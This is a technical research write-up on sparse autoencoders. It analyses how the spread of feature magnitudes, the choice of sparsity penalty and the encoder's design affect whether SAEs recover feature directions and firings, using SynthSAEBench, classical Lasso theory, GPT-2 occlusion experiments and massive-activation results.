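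BatchTopK keeps the b × k largest readings across a batch of b inputs, which amounts to a single cut-off shared by all latents and inputs in the batch.

| Method | A firing survives if its reading exceeds | If every magnitude doubles |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | λ/2 | λ must double to keep the same firings |
| L0 penalty | √λ | λ must quadruple |
| TopK | the (k+1)th largest reading on that input | the same firings survive |
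| BatchTopK in training | the (bk+1)th largest reading in the batch | the same firings survive |
| BatchTopK after training | a fixed τ shared by all latents | τ must double |
| JumpReLU | a learned τ for each latent (√λ in the perpendicular case) | λ must quadruple |

In the perpendicular case, a BatchTopK cut-off of τ keeps exactly the same firings as an L0 penalty with λ = τ². This may partly explain why BatchTopK and JumpReLU had nearly identical F1 scores on SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 20 or 25.

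The formulas may also explain a result in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). When JumpReLU SAEs were trained on perpendicular features, the number of active latents (L0) stayed near the true number of firings over a wide range of λ. The paper attributes this to Anthropic's training method. But the magnitudes in that toy model cluster tightly around 1, so almost any threshold below about 0.5 would keep every firing and leave L0 unchanged. If the magnitudes had extended down to zero, L0 would probably have fallen steadily as λ rose, with no plateau to indicate the right setting.

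### What classical theory adds

Statisticians studied this problem long before SAEs existed, usually with a known dictionary. Their version of the L1 method is the Lasso, which fits coefficients by minimizing squared error plus an L1 penalty. Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*, worked out when the Lasso identifies exactly the right set of nonzero coefficients.

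One requirement is that the smallest nonzero coefficient exceed a bound that grows with both the penalty and the noise. Wainwright also proved a converse, that if the penalty shrinks some coefficient by more than its own size, the Lasso gets the full pattern right at most half the time. In the perpendicular case, this happens when c < λ/2.

The penalty must be large enough to suppress the largest of thousands of noise values. For the simple latents above, the equivalent threshold is about s√(2 ln 4096), or 4.1. Detecting all 34 firings on an input requires a further margin of about s√(2 ln 34), or 2.7. Every firing would therefore have to be at least about 6.8 for the latents to decode a typical input without error. The benchmark's firings, at 4 to 5, are well below that. Lowering the threshold to 3 would leave only about one input in 250 free of false alarms.

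A Lasso solver has an advantage over these latents, though. It fits all the coefficients jointly, so it can account for interference, and SynthSAEBench contains no other noise. What it needs is enough dimensions. For random Gaussian dictionaries, Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, gives the requirement for k nonzero coefficients out of N as

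D > 2k · ln(N − k) + k + 1

With D = 768 and N = 16,384, the formula allows up to 37 firings. It is exact only in the limit of large problems, but the benchmark's average of 34 falls just inside the range where the Lasso should work. A minimum firing strength near 3 therefore limits latents that read the activation once, but a joint solver with the right dictionary could detect weaker firings.

The distribution of the nonzero values matters too, and for some algorithms much more than for others. Sturm (2011), in *Sparse Vector Distributions and Recovery from Compressed Sensing*, tested 15 recovery algorithms on seven distributions, with known random dictionaries of 400 directions and no noise. Coefficients of equal size and random sign were generally the hardest to recover. In the setting with the most measurements, about 217, two of the algorithms compared as follows:

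| Algorithm | Nonzero values recovered, all of equal size | Nonzero values recovered, Laplacian (many small, a few large) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 minimization | up to about 76 | up to about 67 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | up to about 48 | up to about 95 |

Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy method that picks the direction that best matches the activation, refits all the coefficients chosen so far, subtracts the result and looks for the next match in what remains. Unequal magnitudes help because the strongest firing stands out, and removing it makes the rest easier to read. For example, in an activation of length 28, a single firing of 20 supplies about half of the squared length, and subtracting it lowers s from 1.0 to 0.7. A related method in Sturm's comparison divides the length of the remainder by the square root of the dimension at each stage and accepts readings that exceed two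 to three times that value, a threshold similar to those derived above.

Even L1 methods can benefit from unequal values. According to *The Price of Competition* (2020), as the Lasso's penalty decreases, it makes its first false selection much earlier when all true effects are equal than when they differ as much as possible.

These results seem to contradict the minimum-signal condition, since a wide spread includes many values close to zero. But Sturm's algorithms could recover extremely small coefficients because there was no noise, and Sturm left open how noise would change the rankings. An SAE's one-pass encoder never removes the interference, so the theory that includes noise applies better to SAEs.

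Greedy methods are also less attractive when the dictionary is unknown. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents greedily, one at a time, had the best explained variance on SynthSAEBench but poor MCC and F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs learned to fit the interference instead of the features.

### Why trained probes do better

Some linear detectors do better than the simple latent. For a feature that fires on 0.5% of inputs with a mean magnitude of 4.9, the simple latent's F1 would be about 0.92, allowing for the benchmark's usual within-feature spread. That is better than the best SAE's 0.88 but clearly worse than the 0.974 average of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's linear probes.

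The probes were logistic regressions, one per feature, trained on activations labeled with the true firings. Each probe used whichever of 499 thresholds gave the highest F1. On average, the probes detected 96.8% of firings, and 98.0% of their detections were correct.

A probe's weights can differ from d. In the two-feature example from the first section, projecting onto the line perpendicular to d₂ removed all the interference. No direction can remove the interference from all 16,383 other features, but a probe can reduce interference from those with the most energy while losing little of its own signal.

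A detector can also use features that fire together, such as the parents and children in SynthSAEBench's hierarchy. Suppose a parent fires on 5% of inputs and its child on 0.5%. When the parent is active, the odds against the child firing drop from 199:1 to 9:1, and the best threshold for a magnitude of 4.9 drops from 3.5 to 2.9. A linear probe can approximate this by adding some of the parent's direction to its weights. This makes it a better classifier, but its output no longer measures only the child's magnitude.

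A standard SAE encoder has the same form as a bank of probes, with a weight vector, a bias and a cut-off for each latent. Training can therefore explain the gap between 0.88 and 0.974, but the encoder's form can't. An SAE has no labels and learns from reconstruction error. With 4,096 latents to cover 16,384 features, it can reduce that error by mixing features in the same latent.

Linear readers do run into a limit in more crowded spaces. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a million concepts with 100 active at a time. Nonlinear sparse recovery needs about 920 dimensions, while linear recovery needs about 20,000, more than the 4,096 of a typical language model.

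An encoder can get past this limit by reading the activation more than once. If a first pass accounts for three quarters of the energy, the remaining interference has an s of 0.5 instead of 1, and a firing of 2 stands out as clearly as a firing of 4 did before. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude built such an encoder by adapting LISTA, a 2010 algorithm that refines its estimate over a few steps. Together with several other changes, the new encoder raised F1 on SynthSAEBench from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the probes. A commenter on the post reported an F1 of 0.989 with a simpler correction, which takes each active latent, subtracts the contributions of all the others, and checks whether its reading is still strong enough.

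There is some disagreement about whether better encoders would solve the problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with an iterative solver and still got poor results on new combinations of features. The same solver was nearly perfect when they gave it the true dictionary, so they attribute the poor results to the learned directions. Chanin's result suggests otherwise, since F1 matched the probes even though MCC was only 0.84. But Chanin tested on the same kind of data used in training, where an encoder can compensate for imperfect directions by learning which features tend to fire together. On language models, the LISTA encoder failed at the step size that worked on the benchmark, and at smaller steps Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise.

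## Does a wider spread of magnitudes help or harm recovery?

The detection calculations in the last section assumed each latent's direction was known. An SAE also has to learn these directions, and a wide spread of magnitudes seems to make that easier, though it makes firings harder to detect. The main evidence is an experiment on SynthSAEBench that changed several other things along with the spread.

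### The SynthSAEBench experiment

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature in the benchmark the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10, leaving the means between 4 and 5. They trained five types of SAE on the resulting data, all with an L0 of 25. At high standard deviations, MCC was higher and F1 was lower for every type. Explained variance also fell.

They attribute the fall in F1 to weak firings, as mentioned earlier, and the rise in MCC to feature directions becoming more prominent.

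They had no explanation for the results of the plain L1 SAEs. At the benchmark's default settings, the same five types score as follows at an L0 of 25:

| SAE type | MCC | F1 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.693 | 0.446 | 0.835 |
| L1 | 0.604 | 0.556 | 0.765 |

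L1 SAEs have the lowest MCC here but the highest of all five at large deviations. Matryoshka SAEs started near 0.79 and also improved, so L1 SAEs must have gained about 0.19 or more to end above them.

The general rise in MCC is easier to understand. Training minimizes squared error, so strong firings have the most influence on the learned directions. If magnitudes are exponentially distributed, the 14% of firings that exceed twice the mean account for 68% of a feature's total squared magnitude. On an input with 34 active features, the strongest one supplies about a quarter of the activation's squared length, compared with 3% if all the magnitudes are equal. A latent can therefore learn its direction mostly from inputs where its feature stands out, but F1 does not give those inputs extra weight.

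### What else changed along with the spread

At a standard deviation of 10, about a third of draws are negative, and SynthSAEBench sets them to zero. The table shows the effect on a feature with a mean of 4.5 and no parent in the hierarchy. The last two columns compare energy and interference with their values at a deviation of 0.5, assuming every feature changes in the same way.

| Deviation | Draws set to zero | Mean of the rest | Coefficient of variation of the rest | Energy | Interference (s) |
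|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 4.5 | 0.11 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 4.6 | 0.42 | × 1.2 | × 1.1 |
| 5 | 18% | 6.1 | 0.63 | × 2.1 | × 1.4 |
| 10 | 33% | 9.9 | 0.70 | × 4.7 | × 2.2 |

As the deviation rises from 5 to 10, energy more than doubles but the coefficient of variation barely changes. That coefficient can't exceed 0.76 for these features, because the surviving draws approach a half-normal distribution as the deviation grows. The top half of the range is therefore mostly a test of something other than spread.

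The extra energy is less of a problem than it looks because interference and the mean of the surviving firings both slightly more than double. Their ratio is about 4.5 at both ends of the table. For a feature drawn to fire on 1% of inputs, the simple latent from the last section, with the best threshold in each case, would detect about 86% of firings at a deviation of 0.5 and 56% at a deviation of 10. Its F1 would fall from about 0.90 to 0.70. Since the ratio is the same in both cases, most of that drop comes from the spread itself.

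In the benchmark's hierarchy, each child's magnitude scales with its parent's, so variation accumulates from level to level. At a deviation of 10, the coefficient of variation would be about 0.7 for a root feature, 1.1 for its child, 1.5 for a grandchild and 1.9 at the bottom level. Total energy would therefore rise by more than the factor of 4.7 in the table, and root features would be harder to detect than calculated.

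Energy would also shift towards the bottom level, where 6,784 of the 8,192 features lie outside the 4,096 most frequent ones. An SAE with 4,096 latents has no room for most of them. This could lower explained variance even if the SAE handled the features it had learned just as well as before.

#### Do the zeroed draws still count as firings?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define a feature as firing whenever the generator's on-off indicator z equals 1, even if its magnitude is zero. If the scoring followed that definition, a third of the firings at a deviation of 10 would add nothing to the activation, so even a perfect detector would reach a recall of only about two thirds and an F1 of about 0.8. The simple latent's F1 would be 0.54 instead of 0.70.

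The published scores suggest that the scoring ignores these draws. In the default benchmark, the generator switches child features on more often than they end up firing, then sets a child to zero whenever its parent is off. Suppose a parent fires on 5% of inputs and its child on 0.5%. The child's z equals 1 on about 10% of inputs, and the hierarchy removes 95% of those. If the scoring counted the removed cases, no detector could recall more than 5% of this child's activations. No feature in the benchmark fires on more than 40% of inputs, so recall for any child would be at most about 40%.

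The linear probes reach an average recall of 96.8% on the 4,096 most frequent features, even though all but 128 of these are children. The scoring must therefore leave out firings that the hierarchy sets to zero. It probably also leaves out firings set to zero by a negative draw, since both kinds of zero end up in the same list of magnitudes. The software's documentation, Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, is consistent with this, because the sampling function it describes returns activations and feature magnitudes but no separate record of z.

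#### Too many active latents

Even if the zeroed draws don't count, they make features rarer. At a deviation of 10, a root feature keeps about 69% of its firings. A child fires only when its own draw and its parent's are both positive, so it keeps roughly 48%, and a feature at the bottom level keeps about 22%.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the true number of active features per input at about 25, counting only the 4,096 most frequent. This is presumably why they chose an L0 of 25. At a deviation of 10, the true number would be 17 or fewer, but the SAEs still had 25 active latents, so at least 8 were surplus.

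Activating too many latents can lower F1 without lowering MCC. At the default settings, raising the L0 of a BatchTopK SAE from 20 to 25 lowers its F1 from 0.818 to 0.732, while its MCC rises slightly from 0.753 to 0.757. Some of the reported fall in F1 may therefore come from a fixed L0 that no longer suited the data.

The improvement in the L1 SAEs is too large to explain this way. Chanin later trained 35 SAEs on the default data, covering the same five types at L0 values from 15 to 45, and none had an MCC above 0.79.

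### How varying magnitudes reveal directions

Suppose two features always fire together, and feature 2 is always half as strong as feature 1. Every activation they produce is a multiple of d₁ + ½d₂, so the data form a single ray. One latent pointing along that ray reconstructs the data perfectly, and nothing in the data indicates that there are two features.

If the two magnitudes vary independently, the activations fill a wedge instead. One edge contains firings where feature 2 is close to zero, so it points along d₁, and the other edge points along d₂. With more features, the wedge becomes a cone with one edge per feature, and the edges are visible only if some firings land near them.

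The next table shows how often that happens for two perpendicular features that always fire together, with independent magnitudes.

| Magnitudes | Joint firings within 10 degrees of an edge |
|---|---|
| Both constant | none |
| SynthSAEBench default | almost none |
| Uniform from 0 to a maximum | 18% |
| Exponential | 30% |

In the SynthSAEBench case, the activations cluster around the diagonal with a standard deviation of about 5 degrees, and the edges of the wedge are 45 degrees away. An SAE would therefore train on data that lie very close to a ray, even though they technically fill the wedge.

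Most features in a language model presumably fire some of the time without a given partner feature. Those separate firings reveal the feature's direction however widely its magnitudes are spread. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) relies on this, because its conditions for identifying features require that two features rarely occur together. They also require that a feature's average magnitude is large enough when the feature is present.

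A child feature never fires without its parent, so its direction must be recovered from inputs where both fire. The benchmark's scaling rule matters here because it makes the ratio of the child's magnitude to the parent's equal to the child's own draw divided by the parent's mean. At the default settings, this ratio is typically 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The two magnitudes therefore keep a nearly fixed ratio, even though each varies somewhat.

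Decode Research warns that when a child feature always fires with its parent, an SAE may encode both in one latent, which is called feature absorption. A latent halfway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Raising the deviation to 10 lets the ratio of the two features' magnitudes range from nearly zero to 3 or more, so a latent that mixes them in a fixed proportion fits few of their joint firings. This poor fit could account for much of the rise in MCC, since nearly all of the 4,096 most frequent features are children. It could also contribute to the fall in explained variance, because one latent can no longer represent both features.

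Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) formalize the argument in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each input activates at most K features and that the magnitudes are "rich", meaning that for any set of K features, no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains all the combinations of magnitudes that occur. Two features whose magnitudes have a fixed ratio fail this condition because their magnitudes lie on one line. Two features that alternate between ten fixed ratios also fail, because their magnitudes lie on ten lines.

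Peng and colleagues prove that, under richness, no other dictionary can describe the data exactly with fewer active entries per input. A dictionary with fewer entries in total would need at least twice as many active at once on some inputs.

Richness is a yes-or-no condition, and any continuous variation in magnitude, however small, satisfies it. The second theorem, which covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right, makes a stronger assumption. It requires every combination of magnitudes between 0 and 1 to occur with at least some minimum density, including combinations where a feature is close to zero. Uniform magnitudes meet this requirement, but constant magnitudes and magnitudes with a floor do not. The SynthSAEBench defaults have almost no density near zero.

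The theorem guarantees recovery of both the direction and the firing pattern of any feature that is common enough relative to the features that don't fit in the dictionary. The benchmark shows a trade-off between the two, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem allows any method of choosing the active entries, while an SAE has only one weight vector and one cut-off per latent.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This result fits the theory but does not test the assumption about magnitudes.

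### A case where independent magnitudes did not help

The result of a toy experiment seems to conflict with the wedge argument. A small network stored four features in two dimensions. We can think of the features as two shapes and two colors. Every input had exactly one shape and one color. The network put the shapes at opposite ends of one axis and the colors at opposite ends of the other. The experimenters trained L1 SAEs on the network's activations to see whether they would learn the four features or the four combinations, such as "red circle".

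In one version, the shape and the color always had equal magnitudes. The SAEs mostly learned combinations of the two, and at one setting only one run in five found any true feature. It is debatable whether this was an error, since all the data lay on the two diagonals and never along a true feature.

In the other version, the two magnitudes were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly, although the wedge argument suggests that this change should have helped recovery.

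Unlike in the earlier example, these four wedges together fill the plane, and each true feature lies on the border between two of them. The edges are therefore much less conspicuous. Both sets of directions can reconstruct every activation perfectly, so which set has the lower loss depends on the L1 penalty.

If the shape has magnitude a and the color has magnitude b, the true features have a total activation of a + b. The combinations need √2 times the larger of a and b. The averages depend on the distribution:

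| Magnitudes, all with mean 1 | Total activation, true features | Total activation, combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal to each other | 2 | 1.41 |
| Independent, uniform | 2 | 1.89 |
| Independent, half-normal | 2 | 2 |
| Independent, exponential | 2 | 2.12 |

Making uniform magnitudes independent reduces the combinations' advantage over the true features from 29% to 6%. Half-normal magnitudes give the two equal penalties because they produce a cloud that looks the same from every angle. With exponential magnitudes, the true features have the lower penalty. The experiment did not include a long-tailed distribution, which by this calculation would have favored the true features.

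The result shows that when features always appear in combinations, an L1 SAE needs a spread of magnitudes with longer tails than the uniform distribution, which several of the synthetic tests use. The result is therefore not strong evidence against spread.

A further variant shows that SAEs can miss the true features even when the loss favors them. When 75% of inputs contained only a shape or only a color, with uniform magnitudes, the average total would be 1.25 for the true features and 1.53 for the combinations. More SAEs learned the true features, but others still learned combinations. Training probably got stuck in those cases, because a better solution was available.

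### Finding a direction and finding its firings

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that recovering a feature's direction does not generally imply recovering its firing pattern, or the reverse. It studies the training objective on unlimited data, so its conclusions don't depend on a poor optimizer or too few examples.

Half of this claim already appeared in the detection calculations, where a latent pointing exactly along d could still miss most firings. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a more extreme failure, in which a latent counts as recovered by cosine similarity but is inert. This can happen when two features point in opposite directions. Many scores, including MCC, ignore the sign of the cosine, so one latent matches both features perfectly. But its encoder passes only positive values,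 so it doesn't activate when the opposite feature fires.

For the other half, take a parent with direction d_p and magnitude c_p, and a child with direction d_c and magnitude c_c. Peng and colleagues point out that their joint contribution can be rewritten for any λ of zero or more (here λ is just a mixing weight, not the sparsity penalty):

c_p d_p + c_c d_c = (c_p + λc_c) d_p + c_c (d_c − λd_p)

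The right-hand side replaces the child's direction with d_c − λd_p and increases the parent's activation to compensate. Both latents fire on the same inputs as before, so F1 is still perfect. But if the two true directions are perpendicular and λ is 1, the child latent's cosine similarity with its true direction is only 0.71. This is why Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchical features guarantees recovery of only the firing patterns.

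According to the ICML paper, the two kinds of recovery coincide under particular conditions, one of which is that a single feature dominates the events that activate a latent. A wide spread of magnitudes should make this more common among strong firings, where one feature can supply much of the activation. Weak firings are less likely to meet the condition because other features then contribute most of the latent's input. The paper also describes a limit in the encoder, where a single ReLU may be unable to approximate the ideal rule for switching a latent on, even when that rule is known.

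### Why L1 might do best at high spread

The parent-child equation may also explain the high MCC of the L1 SAEs. If λ is negative, the child latent includes some of the parent's direction, as in feature absorption. The parent latent's activation is then smaller than c_p and would have to be negative whenever the child is strong enough relative to the parent. SAE activations can't be negative, so a negative λ works only if the child's relative strength has an upper limit. Peng and colleagues rule out a negative λ by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent.

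We can compare three possible child latents on an input where parent and child both have magnitude 1 and their directions are perpendicular. All three reconstruct this input exactly.

| Child latent points along | Cosine with the true direction | Total activation (L1) | Active latents (L0) | Exact on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d_c + d_p | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 | only if the child is no stronger than the parent |
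| d_c | 1 | 2 | 2 | always |
| d_c − d_p | 0.71 | 3.41 | 2 | always |

At the default spread, parent and child have nearly equal magnitudes, so using the mixture d_c + d_p keeps either penalty low and causes little error. The mixture lowers the L1 total whenever both features fire, so L1 training strongly favors learning the wrong direction.

At high spread, the child is often much stronger than the parent, and the mixture no longer fits. The remaining options all use two latents, so an L0 penalty or a TopK rule does not favor d_c over d_c − d_p or any direction between them. An L1 penalty favors d_c, because the true direction gives the lowest L1 total. In terms of the wedge, L1 favors the narrowest pair of directions that still encloses the data. That pair is too narrow when magnitudes barely vary and approximately correct when they vary a lot.

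This would explain why L1 SAEs have the lowest MCC at the default settings and the highest at large deviations, but the explanation is untested. The calculation leaves out interference and the shortage of latents, both of which affect what the SAEs learn. Dead latents are another possible factor, because a latent that never fires still counts towards MCC, usually with a poor match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw none in their L1 SAEs on the default data, but some in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at low L0.

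If the parent-child account is right, child latents in BatchTopK SAEs trained at high spread should often have negative cosine similarity with the parent's direction, and adding a small magnitude penalty to the TopK loss should bring that similarity closer to zero. If dead latents are responsible instead, removing them from the MCC calculation should eliminate most of L1's lead.

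## What happens to weak features beside strong ones?

An SAE trained on features of unequal strength tends to learn the strong ones well and the weak ones poorly or not at all. This is partly because strong features contribute most of the squared error that training reduces. But SAEs also miss weak features when they have spare latents, which the difference in error does not explain.

### Which features repay a latent

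Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a budgeting problem. They assume that different features lie in perpendicular directions and that each latent serves only one feature. The average loss is then a sum over features:

loss = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often feature i fires, nᵢ is the number of latents devoted to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss when it fires. In the simplest case, every firing has magnitude 1, so the best use of N latents is to cover the N most frequent features.

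Unequal magnitudes change the order. Leaving out a feature that always fires at m costs p m², which is its energy. A latent for that feature lowers the loss by an amount that depends on the penalty:

- no penalty: p m²
- L0 penalty: p (m² − λ)
- L1 penalty: p (m − λ/2)²

The last two hold when m is above the detection threshold. Suppose a formatting marker fires on 1% of inputs at magnitude 10, and a politeness feature fires on 10% of inputs at magnitude 2. Setting λ to 1 for L0 and 2 for L1 gives both methods a threshold of 1.

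| Penalty | Saved by a latent for the marker | Saved by a latent for politeness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| L0, λ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| L1, λ = 2 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 8.1 |

If only one latent is left, it should represent the marker, even though politeness fires ten times as often. For the two to be equally good choices, politeness would have to fire on 25% of inputs if there were no penalty, and on 81% under an L1 penalty.

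In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that BatchTopK makes this worse through an "activation lottery", in which rare, very strong firings can crowd out weaker, steadier ones elsewhere in the batch. Their remedy scores every latent over the batch and selects activations only from the top scorers. On Pythia-160M, this gave two to three times as many latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, with similar reconstruction.

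It is weak evidence for the lottery, though. Oozeer and colleagues' L2-norm score ranks firing at 100 on 5% of the samples above firing at 10 on half of them, since the mean squares are 500 and 50. They say the reverse, that the score rewards steadiness. They also built synthetic data with rare strong features and common weak ones, which would have been a direct test, but their own method trained badly on it and they had not yet measured which features each SAE recovered.

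### Energy when latents are plentiful

The part of the energy argument about frequency has better support. In the second synthetic data set of Korznikov and colleagues, all features share one magnitude distribution, but their firing probabilities differ by a factor of up to about 20,000, so energy depends only on frequency. All four SAE types recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. If the features each type recovered were exactly the most frequent ones, the 43% that TopK found would hold about 99% of the energy, and the 7% to 9% that the other types found would hold between 50% and 59%.

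But these SAEs had 3,200 latents for 3,200 features, so every feature could have had its own latent. The rarest features fire about three times in a million inputs, so training sees very few examples of them. Energy seems to affect which solution training finds, as well as which solution would be best.

Energy doesn't explain every failure either. In Korznikov and colleagues' first data set, all features had equal energy, yet BatchTopK failed almost completely while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

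*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses real activations to compare stable latents, which reappear when training restarts from a different random seed, with unstable ones, which don't. Removing the stable latents badly damaged the reconstruction, while removing four times as many unstable ones barely changed it. The energy argument predicts this result if every run finds the high-energy features and finds the others only by chance. But most of the unstable latents fire rarely, so the result is again stronger evidence about frequency than about magnitude.

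The assumption of one latent per feature can also fail. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 5 in their toy model with correlated features, below the true number of firings. The trained SAE, whose latents mixed several features, had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with exactly the right directions. When too few latents can fire, tilting one towards a second feature recovers some of the input that would otherwise be lost. A weak feature may therefore be represented only by a slight tilt in a stronger feature's latent.

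Common features can also take more than one latent each. Michaud and colleagues consider features that occupy several dimensions, such as points on a circle, where each additional latent improves the fit a little. In one of their simulations, a single such feature took so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in language models. In their toy experiments, a feature stopped taking latents early once its points also varied in their distance from the origin, so varied magnitudes may leave more latents for rarer features.

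### Two names in one attention head

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) provides the best evidence on magnitude itself. It shows that SAEs learn the stronger of two sets of features and largely fail to learn the weaker set, even though the network uses both. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this effect occlusion.

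In one experiment, GPT-2 Small received sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, the repeated name, is the subject. One attention head in layer 10 helps to copy the right name. It uses a 64-dimensional vector called a query to select which earlier words to read from, and this vector contains information about both names. Removing either name's information from the query shifts the gap between the two names' log-probabilities by about 0.5, compared with a normal gap of 3.3.

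Makelov and colleagues wrote the prompts, so they knew the right answers. For each name in each role, they averaged the queries over all prompts with that name in that role and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors were slightly longer for indirect objects than for subjects. Frequency should hardly differ between the roles, because the same 216 names can fill either one.

They then trained L1 SAEs on these queries with 1,024 to 8,192 latents, up to 6,000 passes through the data, and penalties that differed by a factor of 100. A name counted as found if some latent detected it with an F1 of at least 0.5. The ranges below are across dictionary sizes.

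| L1 coefficient | Indirect-object names found | Subject names found |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81–85% | 5–10% |
| 0.2 | 38–63% | 1–6% |
| 0.04 | 4–54% | 0% |

No setting found more than 22 of the 216 subject names. A shortage of latents can't be the reason, because the full set of name and word-order features has only about 500 members. (The SAEs did spend ten or more latents on word order, which has just two values.)

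The L1 penalty could exaggerate a modest difference in magnitude. With λ/2 = 1, for example, features of magnitude 3 and 2.5 differ by a factor of 1.44 in energy, but by 1.78 in how much a latent for each would reduce the loss. Yet weakening the penalty did not recover the subject names, so the penalty is at most part of the explanation.

#### Making the strong features weaker

To test whether magnitude was responsible, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a fraction α of the indirect-object vector from each query:

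new query = query − α × (vector for that prompt's indirect object)

This leaves the subject vectors and the frequencies of all names unchanged. They trained SAEs with 1,024 latents and an L1 coefficient of 0.2. With these settings, the SAEs in the main grid found 38% of indirect-object names and 1% of subject names. As α rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs found steadily more subject names and fewer indirect-object names.

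At α = 1 the competing features are gone, so the others do better, as expected. The intermediate values are more informative because both names are still present and only their relative strength has changed. Scale may complicate the comparison. The researchers normally rescaled activations to an average length of 1, and if they did so after the subtraction, the subject vectors also grew relative to the penalty.

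#### A toy version

Features that differ in length might also differ in other ways. For example, the subject vectors might resemble one another. To isolate the effect of length, Makelov and colleagues built artificial activations by adding a random vector from a "strong" set to one from a "weak" set. They drew all directions in the same way and matched only the average lengths to those in GPT-2. Across a grid of 108 training settings, SAEs easily found a latent for each strong feature at an F1 of 0.9 or more, but had more trouble with the weak ones.

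The difference shrank at lower F1 cut-offs and eventually disappeared. An F1 of 0.9 requires precision and recall of at least 0.82, while an F1 of 0.5 requires only that both be at least one third. So in the toy data, weak features do get latents, but those latents make more mistakes.

In GPT-2, about 90% of subject names had no matching latent, even at the lenient cut-off of 0.5. A modest gap in length is enough to cause mild occlusion on its own, and the subtraction experiment shows that strength matters in the real queries too. But strength probably doesn't fully explain why so many subject names had no match. The geometry of the name vectors is the obvious candidate for another cause, since real names are unlikely to point in random directions.

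### One component that dwarfs the rest

Massive activations create a far more extreme imbalance. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes them as often exceeding the usual scale by several orders of magnitude. They can concentrate most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on ten language models, with k = 64 and four times as many latents as dimensions. In GPT-2, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 97% of the variance, although only 1.4% of tokens have unusually long activations. Their figures imply that PC1 contributes a length of roughly 3,000 on those tokens, while the rest of a typical activation has a length of about 64.

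The energy argument implies that the first latent should go to PC1, but five of the ten dictionaries contained no latent closely aligned with it. Four contained exactly one. Each model also had between 38 and 106 latents that were only partly aligned with PC1, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Together, the tiles reconstruct PC1.

#### Why partial alignment costs nothing under TopK

Suppose an activation consists only of a component of size a along PC1. One latent aligned with PC1 can reconstruct it perfectly by firing at a. Two latents can also reconstruct it perfectly if they are tilted from PC1 by the same angle θ in opposite directions. Each fires at a/(2 cos θ), and their components perpendicular to PC1 cancel. The table measures alignment as cos²θ.

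| Alignment with PC1 | Each latent fires at | Total activation (L1) | Squared error if one latent is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single latent) | a | a | a² |
| 0.5 | 0.71a | 1.41a | 0.5a² |
| 0.25 | a | 2a | a² |
| 0.04 | 2.5a | 5a | 6.25a² |
| 0.01 | 5a | 10a | 25a² |

TopK limits the number of active latents, not their size, so with a budget of 64 every row is equally good. The sideways direction is also arbitrary. Different training runs can therefore end up with entirely different tiles.

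The last column shows that removing one latent at a time can be misleading. Deleting a poorly aligned tile can do more damage than deleting the whole component, because the tile no longer cancels its partner's sideways part. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one hurt the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in another run, compared with 47% of all latents.

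Delisle and Tan's reversal need not contradict the finding that stable latents carry most of the reconstruction, because it affects only the top 150 or so latents in the worst-affected models. Over whole dictionaries, importance and reproducibility have a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19.

#### What the weak features lose

The algebra of tiles works for any value of a, however small, but a huge magnitude probably explains why the SAE uses so many tiles. A 1% error in a component of length 3,000 adds 900 to the squared error, more than the 576 that the SAE leaves outside PC1 on average for an ordinary token. Latents that reduce this error lower the total squared error more than latents for anything else on that token.

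The measured activity fits this account. On GPT-2's long activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents had an alignment of at least 0.01 with PC1, leaving about one for everything else. On ordinary tokens, about 3 did.

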